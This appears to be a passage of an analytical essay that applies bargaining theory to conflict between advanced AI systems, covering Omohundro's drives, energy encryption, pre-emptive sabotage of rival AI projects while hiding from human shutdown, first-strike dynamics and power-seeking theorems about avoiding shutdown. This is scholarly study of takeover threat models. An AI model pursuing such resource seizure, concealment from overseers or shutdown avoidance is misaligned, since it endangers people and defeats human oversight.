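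In the example so far, the stronger side has been certain to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the danger is smaller when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, and it has less motive to try because it has to weigh the value of cooperation against the risk of failure. If the chess system's attack succeeds with probability p, and it loses only the 10 units and the trade if it fails, attacking is better only if 100p − 10 > 40, so p must exceed one half. If the theorem prover could also inflict 50 units of damage after a failed attack, p would have to exceed two thirds.

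Shulman also suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. If the chess system had no use for more than 45 units, taking would yield 35, so it would prefer to trade even if it were certain to win.

### Energy encryption

A weaker system can also protect itself by making what it owns less valuable to a thief. Omohundro called one way of doing this "energy encryption". Energy can do useful work only if it is ordered in some way. A hot object next to a cold one can drive an engine, for example, but not once the heat has spread evenly through both. Omohundro suggested that a weak system could collect ordered energy, such as starlight, and scramble it with a key that only it held. If a stronger system took over, the weaker one could destroy the key so that the stronger one could not use the energy.

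Suppose the theorem prover can make 70 of its 100 units useless in this way. Seizing the rest yields 30 − 10 = 20, which is less than the 40 from trade, so the chess system trades. With these numbers, the theorem prover only needs to be able to spoil just over half of its units to make trade the better option.

This defence could fail if the chess system broke the cipher, stole the key beforehand, or struck before the theorem prover could destroy the key. The threat to destroy the key may also not be credible, like the threats of retaliation that Omohundro discussed, because a beaten theorem prover could do better by offering the key in return for being left running. Making the key's destruction automatic would solve that problem, but a false alarm could then destroy the owner's own supply.

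The defence also covers only some of what an attacker might want. A system can scramble the starlight it has already collected, but not the light the star will give off next year, which will go to whoever controls the collectors. Matter and space are even harder to make useless. And if the chess system's main reason for attacking is to remove a possible threat, the prospect of getting no energy may not deter it.

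Even when the defence works, it ensures only that the stronger side prefers some trade to seizure. The theorem prover might have to accept very poor terms, since the chess system would accept anything better than 20. Omohundro presented the idea as one interesting approach to defence, and said that the balance between offence and defence among such systems was "only beginning to be understood".

### A formal model of an indifferent agent

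Benson-Tilsen and Soares put Omohundro's argument about resources into mathematical form, partly to test the optimism of Hall and Waser. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, a single agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it assigns there. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy, and actions can use them up or produce new ones.

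The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities that it assigns to the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It picks whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same in every state of the region, so its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may need some resources to start but loses none of them and produces new ones. An example is building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. The first theorem is that if an agent is indifferent to a region and could fit a cheap lunch there into one of its best plans, at least one of its best plans includes getting resources from that region. The second is that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere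 than it could without them, every one of its best plans includes getting them.

The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. The agent will still always take resource-producing actions there if the resources would improve its results elsewhere by more than Δuᵢ. For example, if the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 5, and the resources would add 8 elsewhere, the agent will take those actions.

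Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe". Every region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1, or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region with four ordered bits, and the other regions contain at least four 0s. Every optimal plan then burns at least three of the four ordered bits. If the agent does care about the region, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. A neighbour who preferred 0s would do badly in both cases.

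The model also counts against the suggestion that powerful systems would leave others alone because space holds so many resources. In the model, an agent that can get resources elsewhere still has reason to take those nearby, and it would pass over a region only if the downsides of getting its resources outweighed their value.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will trade only as long as trade brings in more than taking. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their conclusion comes from comparing the options, as the take-or-trade rule does, and not from the theorems. The theorems concern actions that produce resources, which could include buying something from a region's inhabitants. They show that an indifferent agent has reason not to ignore a region with useful resources,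 but not that it will plunder the region.

We can learn even less from the model about other agents. What happens in a region depends only on the region's present state and the agent's action there, so a neighbour is modelled as part of its region and responds in a fixed way. The regions also affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. A neighbour could destroy resources that the agent had sent into its region, but it could not attack the agent's other regions or its reserves. That rules out most of what would make a neighbour's power comparable to the agent's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent can already predict the results of its actions in the regions where they live. They name competition among similarly powerful agents as a subject for further work. Their model fits a system that faces much weaker neighbours,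 so it is poor evidence about how two equally powerful systems would treat each other.

### Stopping rivals before they exist

If power matters this much, a system with a lead has a reason to keep it. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none, because a new superintelligence could destroy it or force it to divide resources. It would therefore try to stop other projects from building one, and then either remove people's ability to try again or become too strong for any newcomer to threaten. Its deadline would depend on how fast the other projects moved, and the supplement suggests that this could push a young system to act before it was ready.

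One objection is that many groups may be able to build a powerful system, and sabotaging all of them could take more resources than offering a newcomer a share. A leader that builds powerful helpers to do the work may also create new rivals. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that a paperclip-making superintelligence might refrain from seizing everything because it could not control the AIs it delegated the job to. Thompson considers the harder case of a superintelligence that can control them.

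Detection could also limit what the leader can do. According to the same supplement, a young superintelligence would avoid any sign that might lead people to shut it down. But it is hard to sabotage laboratories without leaving signs. And if one system can hide its abilities, others can too, so the leader might not know which projects to stop.

That also makes it hard for a system to know whether it is the leader. Suppose it would have 100 units if it stopped a rival and 50 if it let the rival develop and shared with it. An attack uses up 10 units, and a failed attack gains it nothing. If p is the chance of success, attacking is better when 100p − 10 > 50, so p must be above 60%. A system that isn't sure of its lead might well wait. But if waiting would let the rival overtake it and leave it with only 20 units, attacking would break even at a 30% chance of success. Uncertainty about who is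 ahead therefore favours waiting only if the system does not expect to fall behind. Bargaining models treat such shifts in power as a cause of war in their own right.

The argument for pre-emption is strongest for a system that knows it is far ahead, can find the other projects, and can stop them easily. If any of these conditions fails, the system has some reason to make a deal instead. The supplement adds that a group of superintelligences that had agreed to share resources would not want to share them with newcomers, so a balance among several systems would not remove the motive to stop others from being built.

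### Pacts among the strong

Cooperation among strong systems could leave weaker ones worse off. European states were often enemies, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African state taking part. By 1914, European powers controlled almost all of the continent.

Under the take-or-trade rule, peace between strong systems may be bad for weak ones. Suppose two strong systems each get 40 units from trading with a weak one, which has 100 units that either could seize. If one tried to seize them all, the other would resist, and the attempt would use up 70 units. Taking would then yield only 30, so both keep trading. But if the two agree to take half each, and each uses up only 5 units doing so, each gets 45, and the weak system loses the safety it had because the strong ones distrusted each other. A pact would also undo the protection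 that Thompson finds in competition, since a weak party gains nothing by fleeing to a rival that has agreed to send it back.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical examples, defends this kind of comparison by arguing that many fears about AI extend patterns we already know. The colonial case shows that powers which compete fiercely with each other can still cooperate against third parties. It is weaker evidence that AI systems would do so, because the European states had centuries of experience making treaties with one another, while two AI systems built by different developers might have none.

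The comparison with colonialism may understate the danger to the weaker side in one respect. Colonial economies depended on local labour, much of it forced, so the colonisers needed the people whose land they had taken. A system that could run copies of itself on captured machines might have no use for the machines' former owner.

Other cases from the same period went better for the weaker side. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because Britain and France both found a buffer useful. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty, since each preferred an independent Belgium to one controlled by a rival. A weak AI system might be safe for the same reason if its hardware would give whichever neighbour seized it a dangerous advantage over the others. But this protection depends on the strong parties' calculations about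 each other. Prussia had signed the Belgian treaty, but Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 to get a route into France.

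## Bargaining models of when rational rivals fight

The take-or-trade rule treats the terms of trade as fixed, but a weaker system that expects an attack can offer better terms. Because fighting uses up resources, some offer ought to leave both sides better off than a fight would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) raised this puzzle about states, asking why rational leaders would ever fight. Both sides know beforehand that they will suffer losses in a war, and both would do better to agree at the start to whatever settlement it ends in.

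Fearon, a political scientist, thought that the usual explanations of war don't show why the two sides fail to find a deal that they both prefer to fighting. Two of these explanations are that no world government stops states from attacking each other, and that each side may expect to gain more from a war than it loses. Both explain only why war might look attractive. Saying that two AI systems have conflicting goals likewise doesn't explain why they would fail to find such a deal.

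### The range of possible deals

Suppose the chess system and the theorem prover dispute a hundred machines. If they fight, the chess system has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes all the machines, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 machines. Fighting is then worth, on average, 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 machines to the chess system and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the theorem prover. The chess system should accept 50 machines or more, and the theorem prover 30 or more, so any split that gives the chess system between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

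More generally, let S be the total at stake, p the chess system's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ the costs of fighting to the chess system and the theorem prover. If the chess system gets x, both sides prefer the deal to a fight when

pS − c₁ < x < pS + c₂

Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, the total a fight would waste. Making the chess system stronger moves the range in its favour but does not close it. If its chance of winning were 90%, it would accept no fewer than 80 machines, and the theorem prover would still do better to keep 10 or 15 than to fight.

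Incompatible goals are therefore not enough to explain a fight between rational systems, even if the systems want the same machines and have nothing to trade.

The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if neither knows what it is. Neither side can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. The prize must be divisible, or one side must be able to compensate the other with something else.

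Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that gambling and indivisible prizes matter less than they seem to. Suppose the machines work only as a single cluster, so half of them would be useless on their own. The systems could draw lots, with the chess system having a 60% chance of winning. The draw is worth 60 to the chess system and 40 to the theorem prover, compared with 50 and 30 for a fight, because it offers the same odds without the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The systems would still face a commitment problem, because it is hard to get the loser to accept the result when it could still fight.

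### Secrets and bluffs

Two systems may fail to find a deal because they disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 80 from a fight, and no split of a hundred machines gives 80 to both. In this example, whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%, the systems can't see the range of deals that would leave both better off than fighting, even though it still exists.

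Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate of how a fight would go, so a disagreement must come from something only one side knows. They could resolve it by sharing what they know. But each wants good terms, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes it has a reason to hide it instead.

Japan was in the second position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia might have made concessions if it had known this too. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI system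 that relied on an undiscovered flaw in its rival's software would face a worse version of this problem, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

Systems can also fight when they agree about the odds, if one does not know how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose the chess system believes there is a 70% chance that the theorem prover would lose 30 machines by fighting and a 30% chance that it would lose 10. The theorem prover will accept a demand for 70 machines in either case, but will accept a demand for 90 only if it would lose 30 by fighting. Demanding 90 gives the chess system an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 machines, where 50 is what it expects from a fight. This is more than the 70 it could get for certain, so it demands 90 and knowingly runs a 30% risk of war.

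Asking the theorem prover about its costs would not help, since it would claim they were low even if they were high. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, German leaders gave the warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluster. A state can make a warning more believable by doing something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, but Fearon pointed out that such signals can also raise the risk of war.

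*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophy paper, applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such conflicts because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people have trouble interpreting how AI systems work, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. Two AI systems might understand each other better than people understand either of them. But if a system is improving itself, even a full disclosure of its capabilities might be out of date within days.

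Better information would not prevent every war. Powell cites Fearon's later finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination fairly well, yet many of these wars continue. In Powell's reading of 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, because it grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

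### When one side is about to grow stronger

Self-improvement matters most when it changes the balance of power. Suppose the hundred machines produce 100 units of computing in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period takes all 200 units. If the systems wait until the second period to fight, the winner takes only the remaining 100. Each side loses 10 units by fighting, in either period. The chess system now has a 30% chance of winning, but it is about to finish a redesign that will raise its chance to 90%.

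If the theorem prover attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, the chess system can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, the chess system could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves at most 20 for the theorem prover. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120, so the theorem prover attacks.

Both systems would prefer to avoid war through a deal that gives the theorem prover all 100 units in the first period and 40 in the second, leaving the chess system 60. The theorem prover would get 140 in total instead of the 130 that war is worth to it, and the chess system would get 60 instead of 50. The chess system has good reason to promise this today. But once its redesign is finished, it can get 80 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 60, and the theorem prover can work this out in advance.

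If the redesign would raise the chess system's chance of winning only to 60%, the chess system could get 50 by fighting in the second period. The theorem prover could then get as much as 50 by agreement, for a total of 150 from waiting. But if the chess system drove the hardest possible bargain, the theorem prover would get only the 30 it could expect from a fight, and waiting would be no better than attacking. In this example, a rise to more than 80% makes war unavoidable, while between 60% and 80% the outcome depends on how good a bargain the theorem prover expects later.

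Under Powell's general condition, no peaceful arrangement can satisfy both sides if what the declining side can secure by fighting now plus what the rising side can secure by fighting later is more than there is to share. Here, the sum is 130 + 80 = 210, which is more than the 200 available. With the smaller rise, the sum is 180, so peace is possible.

A longer future makes the problem worse. In Powell's model of an endless series of periods, if war would permanently destroy a tenth of each period's output and both sides care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause war. Even a generous share of the first period's output is worth little compared with all the periods that follow. When the balance of power is shifting, a patient system therefore has more to gain from an early attack.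 Hall's expectation that a long future would make AI systems behave better is reasonable when the balance is stable.

The theorem prover in this example makes no mistake, has not misjudged the chess system's character, and does not have to fear a later attack. As Fearon stressed, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger.

The example assumes that both systems know the odds, that nobody can enforce a promise, and that the chess system cannot stop, slow or share its redesign. It also assumes that the chess system can offer nothing in advance beyond the first period's output. Relaxing some of these assumptions can restore peace. If the chess system had savings, it could pay the theorem prover a little more than 10 extra units at the start. It could also share the redesign, so that its own chance of winning rose less. European powers did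 something similar, called "compensation", when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. Software is much easier to share than territory because the giver keeps its copy. But the chess system would have to show that it had shared all of its improvements, which brings back the problem of secrets.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious about 1914. He thought Germany's fear of Russian growth made it more willing to risk a war, but probably did not cause the war alone. Those shifts in power took years, whereas self-improving systems might go through comparable shifts in weeks, with less time to arrange compensation. But the incentive for preventive war depends on the gap between the systems, so two systems that improved at the same pace could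 both become vastly more capable without giving either a reason to start one.

### Surprise attacks and prizes that bring power

A large advantage to striking first can also make a deal impossible to keep. Suppose the chess system would win 75% of the time if it attacked by surprise but only 45% of the time if the theorem prover did. As before, each side loses the equivalent of 10 machines by fighting. The chess system could then expect 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 machines from attacking first, and the theorem prover could expect 0.55 × 100 − 10 = 45. A split that deterred both would require at least 110 machines, but there are only 100. If the chess system's chances were instead 65% when it attacked first and 55% when the theorem prover did, the systems would need 55 and 35 machines, leaving 10 to bargain over.

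Fearon compares rivals who gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a face-to-face gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages among states have often been large enough to cause war on their own. In 1914, many European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. AI systems that fought by exploiting software flaws might face larger first-strike advantages, since an attack could disable the defender before it noticed anything. Backups out of the attacker's reach would reduce the advantage.

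The prize itself may be a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Computers are the same kind of prize for self-improving systems. If the theorem prover gives up ten machines, the chess system can use them to improve itself and then demand more.

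Concessions that strengthen a rival need not lead to war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side slightly stronger. As long as power changes smoothly, the weaker side concedes a little at a time and the two never fight. War becomes possible when a small concession produces a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. For AI systems, the corresponding question is whether capability rises smoothly with hardware. If the sixty-first machine brings only slightly more speed, the theorem prover can give it up with little risk. But it may fight over that machine if sixty-one are enough to build a far more capable successor and sixty are not. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* likewise treats sudden jumps in AI capability as a source of commitment problems.

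### What greater intelligence would fix

Research on conflict between advanced AI systems adds two causes to Fearon's secrets and broken promises: miscoordination and a preference for conflict.

Miscoordination can happen even when both systems know the whole bargaining range and can bind themselves perfectly. Any division that gives the chess system between 50 and 70 machines is better for both than war, but they must choose one. Suppose the chess system irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 65, and at the same moment the theorem prover commits to fight unless it keeps 45. The demands add up to 110, so they fight. They might make incompatible demands because each was trying to commit first, or because they sincerely disagreed about what was fair. For example, one might favor equal shares and the other shares in proportion to strength.

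A preference for conflict can remove the range. Suppose each system wants the other to have few machines, and cares about this twice as much as about how many it has itself. A 60–40 split is then worth 60 − 2 × 40 = −20 to the chess system and 40 − 2 × 60 = −80 to the theorem prover. With the original odds and costs, war leaves them with 50 and 30 machines on average, which is worth −10 and −70. Both prefer war to this split, and no other division would be better than war for both, because each cares more about the other's losses than about its own. If only the chess system is spiteful, deals remain, but the range shrinks to between about 63 and 70 machines for the chess system. Developers could create such preferences by accident, for instance by rewarding systems for beating each other rather than for doing well.

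Greater intelligence would help most with ordinary errors. A more capable system should be better at estimating the odds and at thinking of settlements that others would miss. Intelligence would help less with deliberate secrecy, since a more capable system might also be better at bluffing. It would not change a spiteful system's goal, because the system would protect that goal like any other. Greater intelligence alone would also not stop the theorem prover from attacking when it faces a rival's redesign, because it attacks on the basis of a correct calculation.

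The theorem prover could benefit if its rival had a new way to make a binding promise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI system might change its own utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising and threatening. (The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) If the chess system made itself dislike breaking its promise as much as losing 30 units, fighting in the second period would be worth 80 − 30 = 50 to it, less than the 60 it had agreed to accept. It would then keep its promise, and the theorem prover would have no reason to attack.

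As with a vengeful utility function, the change works only if the other side can see it, and Miller and colleagues note that the system's utility function would have to be at least partly observable. They also list resisting blackmail and engaging in it among the possible uses. The chess system could just as well make itself prefer war to any share below 69 machines. If the theorem prover did something similar at the same time, their greater ability to commit would lead to war over a dispute they could have settled.

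Binding promises and open inspection face two further obstacles. First, the systems might need them most early on, when power is shifting fastest. At that stage, letting a rival inspect one's code could reveal weaknesses, and building trustworthy inspection takes time away from keeping up. Second, there may be limits to what any system can verify. Predicting how an equally complex rival will behave in every situation could take more computation than either has, and the rival could keep a hidden copy that behaves differently. So the claim that advanced systems would always avoid wasteful fights is true only if, in addition to being intelligent, they have the means to make and check promises before the dangerous shifts in power.

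### Would they fight until one was left?

A more pessimistic view is that several powerful systems with incompatible goals would fight until one remained. If one system's goal is to turn all available matter into paperclips and another's is to turn it into pencils, they cannot both fully achieve their goals. New versions of the same system may also be rivals if developers change its goals between releases. On this view, any alliance would last only until its members had defeated their common enemies, and each member would expect the others to betray it.

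Oddly, the argument implies that among weak systems, the slowest to improve would be the most reckless. Suppose a system starts with a 1% chance of overcoming the obstacles it faces, and must then defeat every rival, with all contenders equally likely to win. If its chance of overcoming the obstacles doubles each year while the number of contenders grows by half, its overall chance of winning rises by a third each year, so it should wait. If its chance of overcoming the obstacles grows by half while the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once, even though it will probably lose.

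That calculation assumes that every system except the winner gets nothing, which is the point in dispute. With half the available matter, the paperclip maker could still make half as many paperclips, and a war would destroy some of that matter. The paperclip maker and the pencil maker are therefore in the position that Fearon described, where each unit is disputed but both sides prefer some division to a fight. They could also merge their goals and build one successor that served both. The pessimist has to show that no such deal could hold, because incompatible goals alone do not rule one out.

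Optimists reply that people have trouble keeping the peace largely because they cannot prove their intentions, whereas AI systems might be able to show each other their code. Pessimists answer that two superpowers can't abolish war by signing a contract, and that each AI system would keep looking for a chance to take the other's share. Such a chance would tempt a system that cared about the other only as a means, but the temptation depends on the odds and costs of war, which can make peace hold even without trust. In the first example, once the systems have agreed on 60 machines for the chess system, neither gains by starting a war as long as the odds stay at 60% and surprise gives no advantage.

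This suggests that the danger would be greatest while the systems were improving quickly and unevenly. If improvement later slowed, perhaps because of physical limits, the survivors would find it easier to keep a bargain. Other systems might also join forces against any system that came close to defeating them all. So rapid self-improvement is a good reason to expect some wars, but not to expect war to continue until only one system is left.

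### The polarity problem

One system might still win before the others were able to bargain. In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the future would belong to one superintelligent system (a "unipolar" outcome) or several (a "multipolar" one). A leading system reaches the point where it can start preparing an attack, and a second system reaches the same point some time later and starts preparing a defence. An attack permanently disables any system that has not finished its defence, and fails otherwise. A single system is left when

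attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the leader is ten days ahead. If an attack takes twelve days to prepare and a defence takes five, the leader attacks on day 12 and wins, because the other system's defence isn't ready until day 15. The leader wins even though defending is much quicker than attacking. If an attack takes twenty days, the defence is ready first and both systems survive. The time each system took to become capable doesn't affect the outcome if it was the same for both.

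The prediction is very sensitive to the estimates. With a lag of about 60, an attack time of about 6 and a defence time of about 3, all in the same units and with modest uncertainty, a single survivor is nearly certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability of a single survivor falls to about 0.3%. Nobody has measured these quantities for such systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find some support for a short attack time in work on computer security. If the attacker and defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will then succeed. A defender that can find nearly all of its flaws does much better, so the advantage may pass to defence as both sides invest more.

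In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader attacks automatically. In later versions, it weighs its chance of success against the penalty for failure, and they conclude that it would still usually attack unless that penalty were substantial. Attacking becomes less attractive if a system doesn't know whether it is the leader, because a rival might attack first, which gives it more reason to defend itself. Attacking also becomes less attractive when there are several rivals, because the system has to defeat all of them to be the sole survivor. If it had an 80% chance against each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all five would be only about 33%.

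Uncertainty makes these systems more peaceful, whereas in Fearon's model private information can cause war. The two results are compatible because uncertainty is dangerous when rivals can bargain, since it makes a deal harder to find. When they cannot bargain, it may simply make a potential attacker more careful.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, and they defend this assumption with Fearon's two causes. They argue that the weaker system has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving them. Only systems designed to tell the truth and keep their bargains would avoid this problem, and such systems would not maximize expected utility.

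That last claim is too strong, since a utility function can give weight to keeping promises, just as it can to another party's welfare. The leader might also gain more from continued trade than from an attack, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this would make it more likely that several systems survive. Their model is best read as describing what happens if bargaining fails, and it cannot show how often that would happen.

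A bargain would be especially hard to keep while the weaker system is still building its defence. Once the defence is finished, the leader can no longer destroy the weaker system, which then no longer has to honour any concession it made under threat. This is the kind of sudden shift in power that Powell describes, and it gives the leader a reason to attack while it still can. The weaker system could try to hide its defences until they were ready, but a leader that suspected this might attack even sooner.

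## What the arguments assume about goals

The bargaining models take the systems' goals as given. They assume that both sides want the same machines, still want them after improving themselves, and keep their goals separate. All of these assumptions are open to doubt, and the prospects for cooperation change if any of them is wrong.

### Goals drawn at random

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. A separate random draw sets how much Sia likes each way the world could turn out. The draws all have the same average and are as likely to land a given distance above it as below it. They are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much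 it likes another. Sia then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Given any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If its only options are to split the hundred machines with a rival or to fight for them, there is a one-half probability that it fights. Better odds of winning don't change that probability, because Sia is as likely to dislike winning as to like it.

When Sia has three or more options and the draws follow a bell curve, it has a small bias toward actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action with one certain outcome is a single draw, which can be very high or very low. The value of a gamble is an average of several draws, which tends to fall near the middle and so is less often the highest. Suppose Sia can split the machines or sell its share, both with certain outcomes, or fight with a 60% chance of winning. It then fights about 31%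 of the time, slightly less than a third.

Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several steps. The first is toward choices that lead to more choices. If Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, there is a 90% chance that it prefers one of the later nine, so it probably waits on the first day. The second is toward keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever outcome it likes better. If it changes them, it gets the first outcome together with the change, which it might like or dislike for its own sake. The better of two random draws beats a third draw two times out of three, so there is a two-thirds chance that Sia keeps its desires.

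An agent that prefers to have more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six risk of death but offers the same choice again if Sia survives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so Sia probably plays. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or greater intelligence.

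The best reply to Gallow's analysis is that nobody is likely to build a system like Sia. Because Sia's desires are drawn independently, how much it likes a future with a thousand chess wins is unrelated to how much it likes one with a thousand and one. Goals that come from training on useful work would probably be more regular. If a system always prefers more wins and doesn't care how it gets them, more machines will nearly always help. Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task might be especially likely to want to perform it, but sets the concern aside. The analysis is therefore a good reason not to infer that a system will seek power just because we don't know its goals, but it doesn't show that the chess system wouldn't want more than fifty machines.

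Two systems with random goals might even be easier to reconcile than the chess system and the theorem prover. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and each system ranks them in a random order. The systems will almost never have the same favourite, but on average ten outcomes will be in the top tenth of both rankings, which leaves plenty of good compromises. The goals of the chess system and the theorem prover are alike in that both require computers, and this similarity puts the two systems in conflict.

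### Theorems about power

The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines two attempts to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. The first is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent takes resources from regions it doesn't care about. The second is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on a counting argument.

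An agent might be able to either shut down, which is a single state with no way out, or enter a room from which it can reach several other states. If we assign a fixed set of rewards to all these states in every possible order, the best reward is somewhere other than shutdown in most of these orders, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

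Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, but then the number of states is not what matters, and the argument about shutdown fails too. If the defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, people have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless.

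Thorstad also objects that a system may find power useful without putting it above everything else it values. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for the welfare of others and the rule of law. The agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh such reasons, a mismatch Thorstad calls the "wise fool problem". The models also assume almost nothing about the designers, who would presumably try to avoid dangerous goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it.

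These are reasons to doubt the conclusion Thorstad is examining, that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Two systems can become rivals with much more modest goals. The chess system doesn't need to want every computer in the world, since wanting fifty-one of the hundred is enough for a dispute. The objection about moral reasons is also weak here, because systems that care about each other only as means lack such reasons by definition. Careful designers might never build systems like that, but if there are many developers, two careless ones are enough to produce a pair of rivals.

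One of Thorstad's suggested remedies, an upper limit on the agent's utility, is relevant to rivalry and would work much like Shulman's proposal for systems with modest demands. But even if the chess system and the theorem prover each had no use for more than forty machines, each might still want the twenty idle ones as protection against the other.

### Would a successor share its maker's goals?

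Omohundro expected a self-improving system to keep the same goals through every redesign, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. But the system may not know how to redesign itself without changing its goals.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues from that difficulty. People fear advanced AI because it might have goals that conflict with theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI system has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. If it can't make sure the successor will share its goals, and it wants to protect those goals, it has a reason not to build the successor.

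A system and its successor may compete even if the successor has an exact copy of the first system's goal. Suppose the goal is that the system should itself make as many paperclips as possible. The successor will also try to make the paperclips itself, so the two will compete for steel. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would not learn much.

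The first system could instead train its successor on a reward that they share, so that a paperclip made by either counts for both. But a system does not always learn to want what its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where chests outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. The paperclip maker might have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it had always earned its reward. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but its maker would see it as a dangerous rival for metal.

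Moving the same program to faster hardware looks safer, although Salib points out that the system might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. Running much faster might also change the system's priorities.

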